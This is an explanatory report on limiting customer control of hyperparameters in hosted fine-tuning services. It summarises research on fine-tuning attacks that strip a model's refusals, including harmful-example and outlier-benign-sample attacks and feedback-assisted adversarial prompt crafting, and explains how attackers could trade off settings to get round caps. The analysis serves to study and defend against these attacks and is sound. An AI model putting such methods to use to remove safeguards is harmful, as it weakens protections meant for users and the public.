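# Limiting customer control of learning rate, epochs and adapter settings in hosted fine-tuning

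## What can a customer of a hosted fine-tuning service set, and how could that affect safety?

In hosted fine-tuning, an AI provider trains one of its language models further on a customer's examples and lets the customer use the result over the internet. The training runs on the provider's servers, and the provider keeps the weights, the numbers inside the model that determine its output. Customers use the service to get a consistent style, a fixed output format or better results on a narrow task such as classification. Besides supplying examples, a customer can usually choose some hyperparameters, settings fixed before training starts. These control how far the weights move at each update, how many times the training passes over the data, and how many new parameters it adds.

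Providers also train their models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with fraud or malware. Further training can weaken those refusals, and the settings affect how much. A provider could therefore narrow the permitted range, the set of combinations of settings a customer can use. How much harm this would prevent depends on who is doing the training and how the settings combine.

### From uploaded examples to a served model

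OpenAI's developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning* describes the usual sequence. The customer prepares a file of at least 10 examples, one per line. Each example is a short conversation that ends with the answer the model should give. The customer uploads the file, names a base model and starts a job. OpenAI trains the model, saves a usable copy (a checkpoint) after each pass through the data, and returns a model ID. The customer can then send requests to that ID as to any other OpenAI model. OpenAI is closing this service. It no longer admits new users, and starting January 6, 2027, remaining customers cannot create new jobs, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. Google and Microsoft offer similar services.

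Providers run safety checks before and after training. According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, written when GPT-4o was the newest model on offer, Microsoft screens the training file and fails the job if it finds harmful content above a set severity. After training, it holds simulated conversations with the tuned model and blocks deployment if harmful answers come too often. Customers cannot change the thresholds. OpenAI also tests the finished model, in 13 safety categories, and blocks it if too many answers in any one category fail. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) includes the log of one GPT-4o-mini job run through OpenAI's interface, which shows about 42 minutes of training and then 13 minutes of policy tests before OpenAI enabled the model. A limit on hyperparameters would add to these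 checks, so its value depends on what they miss.

The training step has a simple objective. For each example i, with system prompt s, user message u and target answer a, training looks for a change Δθ to the original weights θ that makes the target answers as probable as possible:

minimise over Δθ: −Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

The fine-tuning loss rewards the model for refusing a harmful request only if the customer's file contains refusals. Otherwise, the model keeps refusing only to the extent that the new updates don't change that behaviour. *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) suggested two reasons why they often do. One is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses earlier training as it learns something new. The other is a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness. Most customer data consists of requests followed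 by compliant answers, and training on it may push the model towards compliance in general.

Fraser and colleagues had a small open model, Llama-3.2-1B, write its own answers to the questions in two public instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, and then tuned the model on those answers. It lost far less safety than when they tuned it on the original answers to the same questions. Training alone therefore did not cause most of the damage, and the newness of the content seems to matter. This result is consistent with forgetting but does not prove it.

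### The benign customer and the attacker

A benign customer has no harmful intent or data and weakens the model's safety by accident. Qi and colleagues give the example of a company that builds a tutoring chatbot for high-school students, trusts the base model's safety training and never tests whether it survived fine-tuning. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for one epoch on the Alpaca dataset, and the share of harmful test requests that drew a fully harmful answer rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. For Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, it rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. Screening the training file offers little protection because the file contains nothing to flag.

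An attacker fine-tunes a model to remove its refusals. Qi and colleagues tested this attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on ten explicitly harmful examples, which raised its harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8% for under 20 cents. The model is old, and providers have added checks since. An attacker may also submit data that looks harmless, so the difference between an attacker and an ordinary customer is intent.

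Limits on training settings have to do different things for benign customers and for attackers. With benign customers, the provider cares about the average harm that models show after training with the settings and data those customers actually use. If some of them choose damaging settings by accident, blocking those settings helps. With an attacker, the provider has to care about the most harmful result that any permitted combination of settings and data can produce, because an attacker can run several jobs, test each model and keep the worst. At 20 cents a job, most attackers can afford to do this. Blocking some settings then helps only if no remaining combination is about as harmful. The same restriction can therefore prevent much of the accidental harm while doing almost nothing to stop attackers, and a study of one group is weak evidence about the other.

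### What each setting does

The **learning rate** sets how far the weights move at each update. Hosted services often expose only a **learning-rate multiplier**, which multiplies a base rate chosen by the provider. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* recommends raising the multiplier if training does not seem to converge, and describes smaller values as slower but more stable. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on benign data generally damaged safety more at higher learning rates.

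The **batch size** is the number of examples that go into each update. An **epoch** is one full pass through the training dataset. Together with the **dataset size**, these two fix the number of training steps, where a step is one update of the weights. For N examples, batch size B and E epochs, the number of steps is

T = ⌈N/B⌉ × E

The brackets mean rounding up, because an incomplete last batch still causes an update. Some training software discards that batch or carries it over into the next epoch, which changes the count slightly. With 100 examples, a batch size of 4 and 3 epochs, each epoch has 25 steps and the job has 75.

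The formula matches the log that Fraser and colleagues printed. They trained on 14,624 examples with a batch size of 32, which gives 457 steps per epoch, and OpenAI's system saved checkpoints at steps 1,371 and 1,828, which are three and four times 457. The ten-example attack on Llama-2 used a batch size of 10 and 5 epochs, so it took only 5 steps.

**LoRA**, short for low-rank adaptation, changes which numbers the training can touch. The method freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, together called an adapter. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* names LoRA as its method. If W₀ is one of the model's original weight matrices, the tuned model uses

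W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here A and B are the trained matrices (B is not the batch size), r is the **rank**, and α is a **scaling** constant. If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, so the adapter holds r × (d + k) numbers. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million entries, a rank-8 adapter has 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Doubling the rank doubles the number of entries in the adapter. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes an adapter size setting and says that a larger adapter can learn more complex tasks but needs more data and longer training.

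The **system prompt** is a set of standing instructions placed before the conversation. The customer writes it into the training examples and can write a different one when using the finished model, so it is not strictly a hyperparameter. OpenAI advises customers to repeat their best-working instructions in every training example, especially if they have fewer than 100 examples. To control the system prompt, a provider would have to restrict text, whereas every other setting on this list is a number.

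### How far the weights can move

Several of these settings act on the same quantity, the total distance that training can move a weight. The reason lies in Adam, a family of optimizers (the rules that turn gradients into updates). Qi and colleagues used a variant of Adam in their open-model experiments, and so did Fraser and colleagues. For every weight, Adam keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares. The gradient measures how the training error changes as the weight changes. With learning rate η, each update is

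Δw = −η × m/√v

apart from corrections for the first few steps and a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose the gradient keeps the same value g. Then m equals g, √v equals the size of g, and the weight moves by exactly η, however large or small g is. If the gradient keeps changing sign, m shrinks while v does not, and the weight moves by less. One step therefore moves a weight by roughly η at most, and T steps by roughly

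|w_T − w₀| ≲ η × T

This bound is rough. A sudden spike in the gradient can make a single step several times larger than η, because the two averages usually cover windows of different length. The variant AdamW also shrinks every weight a little at each step. However, many training programs lower the learning rate during training, and a steady decline to zero halves the bound.

Writing the learning rate as a multiplier k times a base rate η₀, and putting in the formula for T, gives

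|w_T − w₀| ≲ k × η₀ × ⌈N/B⌉ × E

If we assume, for illustration, a base rate of 0.00001 and a multiplier of 1, the bound for the 75-step job is 0.00075. If the provider caps the multiplier at 0.5, the customer can get back to the same bound by training for 6 epochs instead of 3, or by halving the batch size. A provider that wants to limit movement therefore has to limit the product of the learning rate and the number of steps. In practice, doubling the steps doesn't fully make up for halving the learning rate, because smaller batches give noisier gradients that partly cancel, and updates in late epochs tend to point less consistently in one direction than those in the first.

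With LoRA the bound applies to the entries of A and B, and the effect on W follows from the formula above. In the standard set-up B starts at zero and A at small random values. If a₀ is the largest starting entry of A, then after T steps no entry of B exceeds about ηT and no entry of A exceeds about a₀ + ηT. Each entry of the product BA is a sum of r terms, and the factor α/r cancels that r:

|change in an entry of W| ≲ α × ηT × (a₀ + ηT)

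If the scaling constant α stays fixed, a smaller rank restricts the variety of changes an adapter can make but hardly restricts their worst-case size. The constant works much like a second learning rate, so a provider that capped the learning rate but not α would do little to limit the size of those changes.

The bound doesn't predict harm, because it limits only how far each weight can move, and the data determine the direction. In their experiment with self-written answers, Fraser and colleagues used the same learning rate and number of steps for both sets of answers (1,145 steps over five epochs, by the formula). The bound was therefore the same for both, but the loss of safety differed. Qi and colleagues found that 5 steps on ten harmful examples raised Llama-2-7b-Chat's harmfulness rate from 0.3% to 50.0%. The two studies used different models, training methods and tests, so their numbers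 can't be compared directly, but it would be hard to argue from them that a short job is safe.

### The forms a restriction can take

When Fraser and colleagues used OpenAI's interface in June 2025, it allowed a batch size of at most 32. This maximum doesn't limit movement, since smaller batches mean more steps. To limit movement through batch size, a provider would need to set a minimum. OpenAI does require at least 10 examples, but that isn't much of an obstacle, given that ten examples were enough in 2023.

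A **fixed value** leaves the customer no choice. In 2023, Qi and colleagues could set only the number of epochs on GPT-3.5 Turbo, so OpenAI had in effect fixed the learning rate and batch size for every customer. The researchers' attack still reached 88.8% with those two settings fixed.

With an **automatic default**, the provider picks a value unless the customer overrides it. OpenAI's API reference, *Create fine-tuning job*, lists "auto" as an option for batch size, learning rate multiplier and number of epochs, and Google adjusts its default number of epochs to the size of the dataset. Both companies recommend leaving the settings alone on a first attempt. The default probably determines the settings most benign customers use, and a provider could tune it for safety with little inconvenience to anyone, but an attacker can override it. Defaults also don't necessarily keep training light.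 In the worked example in OpenAI's guide, a job on ten short examples with no settings specified is given a batch size of 1 and 10 epochs, which makes 100 steps.

A **hidden base value** is an undisclosed learning rate that the customer's multiplier scales. Google applies the multiplier to a "recommended" learning rate that its tuning guide does not state. The customer can double or halve the rate without knowing what it is, and the highest possible rate is the largest permitted multiplier times the hidden base. The provider can therefore reduce that maximum for one model by lowering its base, without changing the interface. Hiding the base adds little protection against someone who can try several multipliers and compare the results. It also prevents outside researchers from reproducing a hosted job on an open model, because they need to know the learning rate.

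### How researchers measure the loss of safety

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that the tuned model answers. Researchers use the term even when the fine-tuning is benign and there is no attack. They give the model a fixed list of harmful requests, and a judge, now usually another language model, labels each answer as harmful or not. If 66 of 330 answers are labeled harmful, the ASR is 20%. Researchers compare this with the base model's ASR, because few models refuse every harmful request.

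Every part of this procedure varies between studies. The two that supply most of the numbers above already differ in nearly all of it:

| | Qi and colleagues | Fraser and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Test requests | 330, in 11 categories | 440, in 44 categories |
| Judge | GPT-4 with a usage policy and a scoring guide | A Mistral-7B model trained on human-labelled answers |
| What counts as a success | The top score on a scale of 1 to 5 | Substantial help with the request |
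| Randomness of answers (temperature) | 0 | 0 and 0.7 |

Qi and colleagues use "harmfulness score" for an average rating on a scale of 1 to 5, while Fraser and colleagues use it for the share of requests fulfilled. Qi and colleagues call the share of answers that get the top rating the "harmfulness rate". Only the two shares are comparable to an attack success rate (ASR), and a share will be lower if the judge counts only the worst answers as successes than if it counts any real help.

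The system prompt also affects the result. Qi and colleagues tested each tuned model with the system prompt from its training data, and the untuned model with the same prompt for comparison. The untuned GPT-3.5 Turbo scored between 0% and 5.5%, depending on the prompt.

Results also vary by chance. Fraser and colleagues repeated each tuning run on their open models five times with identical data and settings, changing only the random seed, which determines things like the order of the examples. For Llama-3.2-1B after four epochs on Dolly, the share of requests fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%. A nine-point difference between two learning rates, each tried once, could therefore be noise. The choice of test requests is another source of error. If the requests are treated as a random sample, a rate of 75% on 440 requests has a standard error of about two percentage points.

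Dataset size can also confound comparisons of settings. If two datasets differ in size and the researcher holds batch size and epochs constant, the step formula gives the larger one more steps. Fraser and colleagues point out that any difference in safety could then come from the content or from the amount of training. They cut Alpaca down to the size of Dolly for this reason, but few comparisons across studies control for this.

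A high attack success rate (ASR) doesn't necessarily mean that a model's answers are very harmful. In the study by Fraser and colleagues, one tuned model responded to a request for insults to use against a relative with a harmless remark about the economy, and another responded with a list of slurs. The judge counted both as fulfilling the request. GPT-4o-mini, tuned through OpenAI's service, fulfilled fewer harmful requests after tuning than before, but some of its answers were more toxic than any the researchers saw from the base model. The researchers suspect that OpenAI applies additional safeguards during or after training. A test on a hosted model measures the combined effect of the settings and any such safeguards, and an outsider can't separate the two.

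## Which settings do providers expose, and have any been restricted for security?

Amazon, Google and OpenAI all let customers choose the number of epochs and either a learning rate or a learning-rate multiplier. Their limits differ widely, and some exclude almost nothing a customer would want to try. The clearest security restriction came in April 2025, when Google set a minimum learning rate. A provider that wanted to protect its models' refusals would instead set a maximum.

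### Documented limits and defaults

Amazon Web Services (AWS) publishes the most detailed limits. Its Bedrock service hosts models from several developers, including Amazon's Nova, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama, and *Custom model hyperparameters* lists a minimum, a maximum and usually a default for each setting. Google and OpenAI publish fewer numbers. Microsoft's Azure service uses OpenAI's request format, and its *Create a fine-tuning job* includes a random seed, which lets a customer repeat a job and usually get the same result.

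| Service and models | Permitted range | Default | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock: Nova Lite, Micro and Pro | Epochs 1 to 5; learning rate 0.000001 to 0.0001; warm-up steps 0 to 100 | 2 epochs; learning rate 0.00001; 10 warm-up steps | AWS, June 2026 |
| Amazon Bedrock: Claude 3 (closed to new jobs) | Epochs 1 to 10; batch size 4 to 256; multiplier 0.1 to 2 | 2 epochs; batch size 32; multiplier 1 | AWS, June 2026 |
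| Amazon Bedrock: Llama 3.1 and 3.2 (closed to new jobs) | Epochs 1 to 10; batch size 1; learning rate 0.000005 to 0.1 | 5 epochs; batch size 1; learning rate 0.0001 | AWS, June 2026 |
| Google: Gemini | Epochs, adapter size and multiplier, with no stated limits | Epochs depend on dataset size; multiplier 1 | Google Cloud, July 2026 |
| OpenAI (existing customers only) | Epochs 1 to 50; batch size 1 to 256; multiplier above 0, with no stated maximum | Automatic for all three | OpenAI, November 2026 |
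| Microsoft Azure | Batch size and multiplier in OpenAI's format, plus a random seed | Automatic batch size; generated seed | Microsoft, undated |

The limits a provider enforces may differ from those it documents. Fraser and colleagues encountered a maximum batch size of 32 on GPT-4o-mini in June 2025, but OpenAI's API reference now lists a maximum of 256. OpenAI may have raised the limit since then, or its interface may have had a lower limit than the documented one.

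Nova and Gemini customers can't choose the batch size, so the provider decides how many steps an epoch takes. Customers can see the step count, at least at Google. In Google Cloud's sample code for tuning Gemini 3.5 Flash, the finished job includes the step count at each checkpoint. Customers can estimate the batch size by dividing the size of their dataset by the steps per epoch.

Google lets customers choose the adapter size, but AWS and OpenAI list no such setting for their language models. None of the three lets customers set the scaling constant α, so they don't need to cap it.

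One more OpenAI setting, beta, directly affects how far tuning moves a model. It applies to direct preference optimization (DPO), in which the customer supplies pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. DPO penalizes the tuned model for drifting from a reference model, normally the one it started from, and beta sets the weight of that penalty. OpenAI accepts any beta above 0 and up to 2, so a customer can make the penalty very weak. OpenAI could require a higher minimum, but that would not affect ordinary supervised jobs, which have no beta setting.

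### Routes with more control

A limit in one interface does not restrict customers who can tune the same model through another. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists Nova 2 Lite among the models customers can tune there. Customers can also tune it on another Amazon service, SageMaker HyperPod, using a configuration file called a recipe. AWS's sample recipe is for a "full-rank" run, which usually means training the original weight matrices instead of a low-rank adapter. If Amazon capped the learning rate or rank on Bedrock to protect Nova's refusals, it would also need an equivalent cap on HyperPod.

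Limits are harder to define when a service exposes the training loop, the code that asks for each update. There is then no epoch setting to cap, because the customer decides when to stop, and the learning rate can change from one update to the next. The movement bound in the previous section becomes a sum over the learning rates of all T steps:

|w_T − w₀| ≲ η₁ + η₂ + … + η_T

To limit how far fine-tuning moves a model's weights, the provider would have to keep a running total of that movement for each model and refuse further updates once the total reached a set limit. This is more precise than separate caps on epochs and learning rate, which control movement only indirectly. But like any limit on distance, it does not account for what the model learns from the data.

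Nova's warm-up setting lowers the same sum, because the learning rate climbs gradually to the value the customer has chosen. If it climbs in a straight line over W steps and then stays at η, a job of T steps, where T is at least W, has a total of about η × (T − W/2). For a 100-step job, that is about 95η with the default 10 warm-up steps and 50η with the maximum of 100. Longer warm-up reduces movement, so a safety limit on this setting would have to be a minimum. AWS currently advises against long warm-ups on small datasets, because the learning rate might never reach its set value.

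### How far customers can go beyond the defaults

If the dataset and batch size stay the same, the bound on movement grows in proportion to the learning rate times the number of epochs. Dividing the largest permitted product by the default product therefore gives the most that a customer can raise the bound through these two settings:

- Nova: (0.0001 × 5) ÷ (0.00001 × 2) = 25
- Claude 3: (2 × 10) ÷ (1 × 2) = 10
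- Llama 3.1 and 3.2: (0.1 × 10) ÷ (0.0001 × 5) = 2,000

The Claude 3 figure leaves out the batch size, which customers could also change. With 3,200 examples, an epoch takes 100 steps at the default batch size of 32 and 800 steps at the minimum of 4. Using the minimum batch size with the largest multiplier and epoch count raises the bound by a factor of 80 instead of 10. The real increase in movement would be smaller than the bound suggests, but a provider that set its limits from epochs and multiplier alone would still underestimate how much movement it was permitting.

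These ratios measure distance from a default, so they do not rank the models by safety: the defaults may differ in how much they damage refusals. AWS does not state the base learning rate behind Claude's multiplier. If that base is very low, ten times the default could still do little damage.

The ratio for Llama is so large that the upper limits have little practical effect. A learning rate of 0.1 lets each trained weight move by about 0.1 in one step, which is a big change for a language model. Training at that rate would most likely ruin the model's answers to all requests, so few customers of any kind would want it. A tighter ceiling would also do little to stop attackers, who can download Llama's weights and train them on their own hardware.

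AWS explains its recommended settings mainly in terms of training quality. It based the Nova defaults on its own assessment across tasks and dataset sizes, and says that two epochs work in most cases. It discourages customers from raising the learning rate to speed up training, because that may make the result unstable. AWS also notes that extra epochs cost more, since it charges for the text processed. This gives customers with large datasets a reason to keep jobs short, but the extra charge hardly matters for a job on ten examples. AWS gives no safety reason for the maximums.

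Each AWS limit applies to one setting, so a customer can choose every maximum at once. A limit on the product of learning rate and epochs would let customers use the full range of either setting if they lowered the other. For Nova, a product limit of 0.0001, five times the default, would allow 5 epochs at a learning rate of 0.00002 or 1 epoch at 0.0001, but would block 5 epochs at 0.0001.

The same calculation isn't possible for OpenAI, because it documents no maximum learning-rate multiplier and chooses its defaults separately for each job. Only the epoch limit can be compared with a default. In the ten-example job from OpenAI's guide, OpenAI automatically chose 10 epochs, so the maximum of 50 allows five times as many. A customer can raise the bound further by increasing the multiplier.

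### Whether customers can still tune Claude

AWS still publishes tuning limits for Claude 3, but customers can no longer start jobs under them. *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (AWS, 2024) announced that tuning was generally available for Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest Claude 3 model, and called Bedrock the only fully managed service for tuning Claude. In July 2026, Claude 3 Haiku was still the only Claude model on AWS's list of tunable models, and AWS offered tuning for it only in its Oregon region.

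By then the entry was out of date. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, Claude 3 Haiku entered "Legacy" status in Oregon on March 10, 2026, and AWS accepts no new fine-tuning jobs on Legacy models. Customers who had already tuned the model could keep using it until September 10, when AWS retired it in Oregon and most other regions. AWS's *Claude 3 Haiku* confirms that requests there now fail. AWS kept the model available until November in a few regions, including Seoul and Zurich, but did not list tuning as available in any of them.

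Anthropic's tutorial *Finetuning Claude 3 Haiku on Bedrock* (Hershey, 2024) is poor evidence that customers can tune the newer Claude Haiku 4.5, although its code names that model as the base. The title and text refer to Claude 3 Haiku, and the tutorial shows customers how to train the model to answer in JSON, a structured data format. The tutorial was published on August 19, 2024, but Haiku 4.5's identifier contains a date in October 2025, so someone must have edited the code later. An automatic replacement of old model names would explain the mismatch. Haiku 4.5 is also absent from AWS's list of July 2026.

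The tutorial is more useful as an example of ordinary settings. Hershey uses 5 epochs, a batch size of 4 and a learning rate multiplier of 1. That is 2.5 times as many epochs as AWS's default for Claude 3 and, on a dataset of reasonable size, about eight times as many steps per epoch. The bound on movement is therefore about 20 times the default, although the demonstration only changes the output format. A provider that allowed nothing above its defaults would have blocked this job.

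Llama customers on Bedrock are in a similar position. Llama 3.2 became a Legacy model in January 2026, and Llama 3.1 and 3.3 followed on September 30. Amazon's Nova models are the only language models on AWS's July list still open to new tuning jobs, though AWS may have added others since.

### OpenAI's changing settings and the end of its service

OpenAI has both reduced and expanded its customers' control over these settings. In *Finetuning*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one customer describes tuning the older davinci model with 2 epochs, a batch size of 8 and a learning rate multiplier of 0.16, so customers could once set all three. When OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in 2023, customers could set only the number of epochs, and the attack by Qi and colleagues still succeeded. OpenAI later restored the other two settings, as another customer notes in the thread, and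 all three are still in its API reference.

The second customer also claims that OpenAI had fixed the learning rate "quite high" when customers could adjust only epochs. Customers could not see the rate, so this customer was guessing from how the tuned models turned out. If the guess is right, removing the choice may have made accidental damage more likely, because nobody could select a lower rate. A fixed learning rate protects refusals only if the provider sets it low. The thread doesn't give OpenAI's reasons for removing or restoring the settings, so neither change can count as a documented safety measure.

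OpenAI is now closing self-serve fine-tuning in three stages, which OpenAI announced on May 7, 2026:

- From May 7, 2026, organizations that had never run a fine-tuning job could not start one.
- From July 2, 2026, organizations also lost access if they had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days.
- From January 6, 2027, the remaining customers cannot create new jobs.

Customers can keep using their tuned models until OpenAI retires the base model, which for most of them will be soon. OpenAI has scheduled GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions to shut down on January 14, 2027, along with all their fine-tuned versions. A customer who tunes one of these models on the last permitted day will have about a week to use it. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo are scheduled to shut down earlier, on October 23, 2026.

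OpenAI's notice gives no reason for the closure. Two statements published alongside it concern only the retirement of models. In one, OpenAI says it retires older models as it launches "safer and more capable" ones. In the other, from April 2026, it describes a particular group of model retirements as a way to improve reliability and simplify the choice of models. Neither supports the conclusion that OpenAI is ending fine-tuning for safety. The closure will prevent all new fine-tuning jobs on the self-serve platform, including both harmful and useful ones.

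### Google's 2025 restriction

Google gave a security reason for restricting two settings in the Gemini API, its general interface for developers. Labunets, Pandya and colleagues showed in *Fun-tuning* (2025) that the feedback a provider returns during tuning can help someone write adversarial prompts, inputs that make a model follow an outsider's instructions. They reported this to Google on November 18, 2024. In early April 2025, Google raised the minimum learning-rate setting from 10⁻⁴⁵ to 0.001 and the minimum batch size from 1 to 4.

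Google told the researchers it was "capping the learning rate", but the new limit was a minimum. According to Google, the minimum prevents very small changes to the model, and the larger batches stop people from matching the reported training results to individual inputs. Both measures were meant to protect the original Gemini models from better-crafted prompts, and Google did not present them as a way to preserve refusals in customer-tuned models.

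The learning-rate floor works against that purpose. Refusals are generally safer when the weights move less, and a floor rules out the gentlest settings while still allowing the most damaging ones. A provider could serve both aims by setting a floor to protect against leaked information and a ceiling to limit damage to refusals. AWS already restricts Nova's learning rate to between 0.000001 and 0.0001, although it gives neither aim as a reason.

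How much the two aims conflict depends on how high the floor is. The researchers call Google's number a "learning rate parameter", and some services treat such a number as a multiplier of a hidden base rate. If 0.001 is a multiplier, customers can still train at a thousandth of the base rate, which would barely change the model, so the floor would not hinder a cautious customer. If 0.001 is the learning rate itself, it is ten times the highest rate that AWS permits for Nova. Suitable rates vary between models and training methods, but a floor that high could force customers to train much more heavily than they need.

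The minimum batch size, by contrast, limits movement. A job with 100 examples and 3 epochs takes 300 steps at a batch size of 1 and 75 steps at a batch size of 4. For a given learning rate and number of epochs, Google's change therefore cut the bound on movement to about a quarter for anyone who had used a batch size of 1. An attacker could offset this by changing the other settings, but a benign customer who left them alone would get less movement.

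Labunets and colleagues found that OpenAI also introduced a minimum learning-rate multiplier. Around January 2025, it began rejecting values below 0.00001, after accepting values as low as 10⁻³¹. They knew of no explanation and had not yet reported anything to OpenAI. The range published in OpenAI's API reference from November 2026 omits this minimum and requires only that the multiplier be above 0. For Claude on Bedrock, Labunets and colleagues list a minimum multiplier of 0.1, which AWS still documents. Neither minimum limits how much a customer can change the model's weights.

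The researchers doubt that restricting hyperparameters is a good general solution to the problem they found, mainly because ordinary developers also need to control them. This objection concerns the effect on developers, so the restrictions could still work.

Google's restriction was brief. In May 2025, Google retired Gemini 1.5 Flash-001, the last model that customers could tune through the Gemini API, according to its *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API*. Google still listed no tunable model there in April 2026, although it said it planned to bring the feature back. Customers can still tune Gemini on Google's enterprise cloud platform, previously called Vertex AI. Labunets and colleagues had also recorded a minimum multiplier of 10⁻⁴⁵ on that platform, but an authorization error kept them from checking it again in April 2025. Google's current tuning guide gives no minimum, so it is unclear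 whether the restriction ever applied there.

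## How strongly do learning rate and batch size affect the loss of safety?

The learning rate strongly affects how much safety training survives, while batch size has a smaller and less regular effect. In the clearest comparisons, raising the learning rate by a factor of 2.5 to 5 increased the share of harmful requests that the tuned model answered by 18 to 66 percentage points. A low cap on the learning rate would therefore probably prevent a good deal of accidental harm, and it would weaken some attacks. But the learning rate at which harm rises sharply differs between models, training methods and datasets, so a provider can't copy a cap from a published experiment.

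### Benign data at two learning rates

In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca for one epoch with the officially recommended learning rate of 0.00002 and batch size of 128. They also tried a higher rate and smaller batches. The last column below gives the share of 330 harmful requests that got a fully harmful answer. Before tuning, that share was 0.3%.

| Learning rate | Batch size | Bound on movement (relative) | Random-walk estimate (relative) | Fully harmful answers |
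|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 128 | 1 | 1 | 16.1% |
| 0.00005 | 128 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 34.2% |
| 0.00002 | 16 | 8 | 2.8 | 23.6% |
| 0.00005 | 16 | 20 | 7.1 | 46.4% |

The two middle columns are calculated. The bound is the learning rate times the number of steps, as before. The random-walk estimate assumes that the updates point in unrelated directions and partly cancel, so the distance grows only with the square root of the number of steps.

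The higher learning rate roughly doubled the harm at both batch sizes. Cutting the batch size from 128 to 16 gave the model eight times as many updates, but raised harm by only 7.5 points at the lower rate and 12.2 at the higher one. The 7.5-point increase could be due to chance, since Fraser and colleagues saw a nine-point spread between random seeds on another model.

The bound also puts two of the jobs in the wrong order. It allows about three times as much movement for the job with a batch size of 16 and the lower learning rate as for the job with a batch size of 128 and the higher rate, but the second job did more damage. The random-walk estimate gives the two jobs nearly equal movement, which fits the results better. A provider that capped only the product of learning rate and steps could block the job that scored 23.6% and permit the one that scored 34.2%, so it would need a separate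 cap on the learning rate.

Even with the recommended settings, the model gave fully harmful answers to 16.1% of the requests. A provider that allowed nothing more aggressive would have kept a careless customer from reaching 46.4%, but the resulting model would still have been much less safe than the original.

### What a careful choice of settings achieves

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* that bad training settings cause much of the damage that earlier researchers had blamed on fine-tuning itself. They varied the learning rate, batch size, number of epochs and gradient accumulation. Gradient accumulation adds up the gradients from several batches before each update, which has nearly the same effect as a larger batch.

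A low learning rate might protect refusals only because the model learns less. To check this, Kim and colleagues trained the jobs with gentler settings for more epochs and measured each model's usefulness with MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks that GPT-4o scored from 1 to 10. They found that lower learning rates, larger batches and more gradient accumulation could reduce harmful answers while usefulness stayed about the same.

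Their default was a learning rate of 0.00002 with a batch of 8 on each of two processors, which normally means 16 examples per update. The table compares it with the best combination they found. The attack success rates (ASRs) come from 520 harmful requests, and the last column shows how well the models handled complicated but harmless requests.

| Model and training data | ASR, default settings | ASR, best settings | Score on harmless requests, default and best |
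|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Dolly | 16.0% | 4.6% | 80.5 and 74.8 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Alpaca | 18.5% | 8.1% | not reported |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Dolly | 63.5% | 13.3% | 88.6 and 80.0 |
| Phi-3-3B, Dolly | 49.0% | 18.3% | 82.9 and 77.6 |

Better settings removed between 56% and 79% of the measured harm. For benign customers this is the strongest evidence that settings matter, because it covers three model families and the researchers checked that the models had still learned something. (They got the rate on Dolly down further, to 2.7%, by averaging the weights during training.)

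The default that Kim and colleagues started from was fairly harsh, though. They say they followed the settings of Qi and colleagues, who used a larger batch size of 128 for their main benign experiments. Some of the improvement may therefore come from undoing the smaller batch. The paper also doesn't list the winning combinations, so others can't reuse them. If the researchers picked the winners using the same 520 requests, the reported rates look slightly better than they should.

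The scoring was crude too. For the two Llama rows, an answer counted as safe if it contained any phrase from a list that includes "illegal" and "Hello!", so a harmful answer with one of those phrases would pass and a meaningless answer without them would fail. The same models' scores also improved when GPT-4o rated them on a scale of 1 to 5, with the average falling from 1.59 to 1.34 on Dolly and from 1.63 to 1.34 on Alpaca.

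The safer settings lowered scores on harmless requests by 5 to 9 points. Llama-2's MT-Bench score rose from 4.46 to 4.89 on Dolly but fell from 4.98 to 4.67 on Alpaca. Kim and colleagues also note that finding good settings takes expensive trial and error. This is a reason for the provider to do the search once per model and build the result into its defaults, since few customers would pay for it themselves.

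A strict cap would also restrict customers whose data does almost no harm to safety. When Kim and colleagues tuned Llama-2 on 15,000 examples from ORCA, a third instruction dataset, the model answered none of the harmful requests. With 50,000 examples, it answered 0.19% of them.

### Deliberate attacks at low and high rates

An attacker can do a lot of damage to a model's safety with carefully chosen examples that look harmless. In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 unusual examples from Dolly. The model's average harmfulness score, on a scale of 1 to 5, was 3.71, compared with 1.21 when they used 100 random examples from the same dataset.

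Harm from the selected examples rose with the learning rate and reached a plateau at rates above 0.00005. Guan and colleagues suggest that a conservative rate could be a simple mitigation. Lowering a cap on the learning rate would reduce this harm only if the new cap were below the plateau.

Batch size had a different effect, with harm peaking at sizes between 10 and 20. With 100 examples, a batch size of 10 gives 10 updates per epoch and a batch size of 1 gives 100, so the jobs with the most updates did not produce the most harmful models. One possible reason is that very small batches made the model's answers worse in general, including the harmful ones. Google's minimum batch size of 4 would still have let customers use the most harmful sizes.

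In another experiment, Guan and colleagues mixed a few selected examples with 2,000 from the Dolly dataset. Smaller batches did substantially more harm, and the researchers warn that people with little computing power may face a higher risk because they often have to use small batches. In hosted fine-tuning, the provider supplies the hardware and could choose a larger batch.

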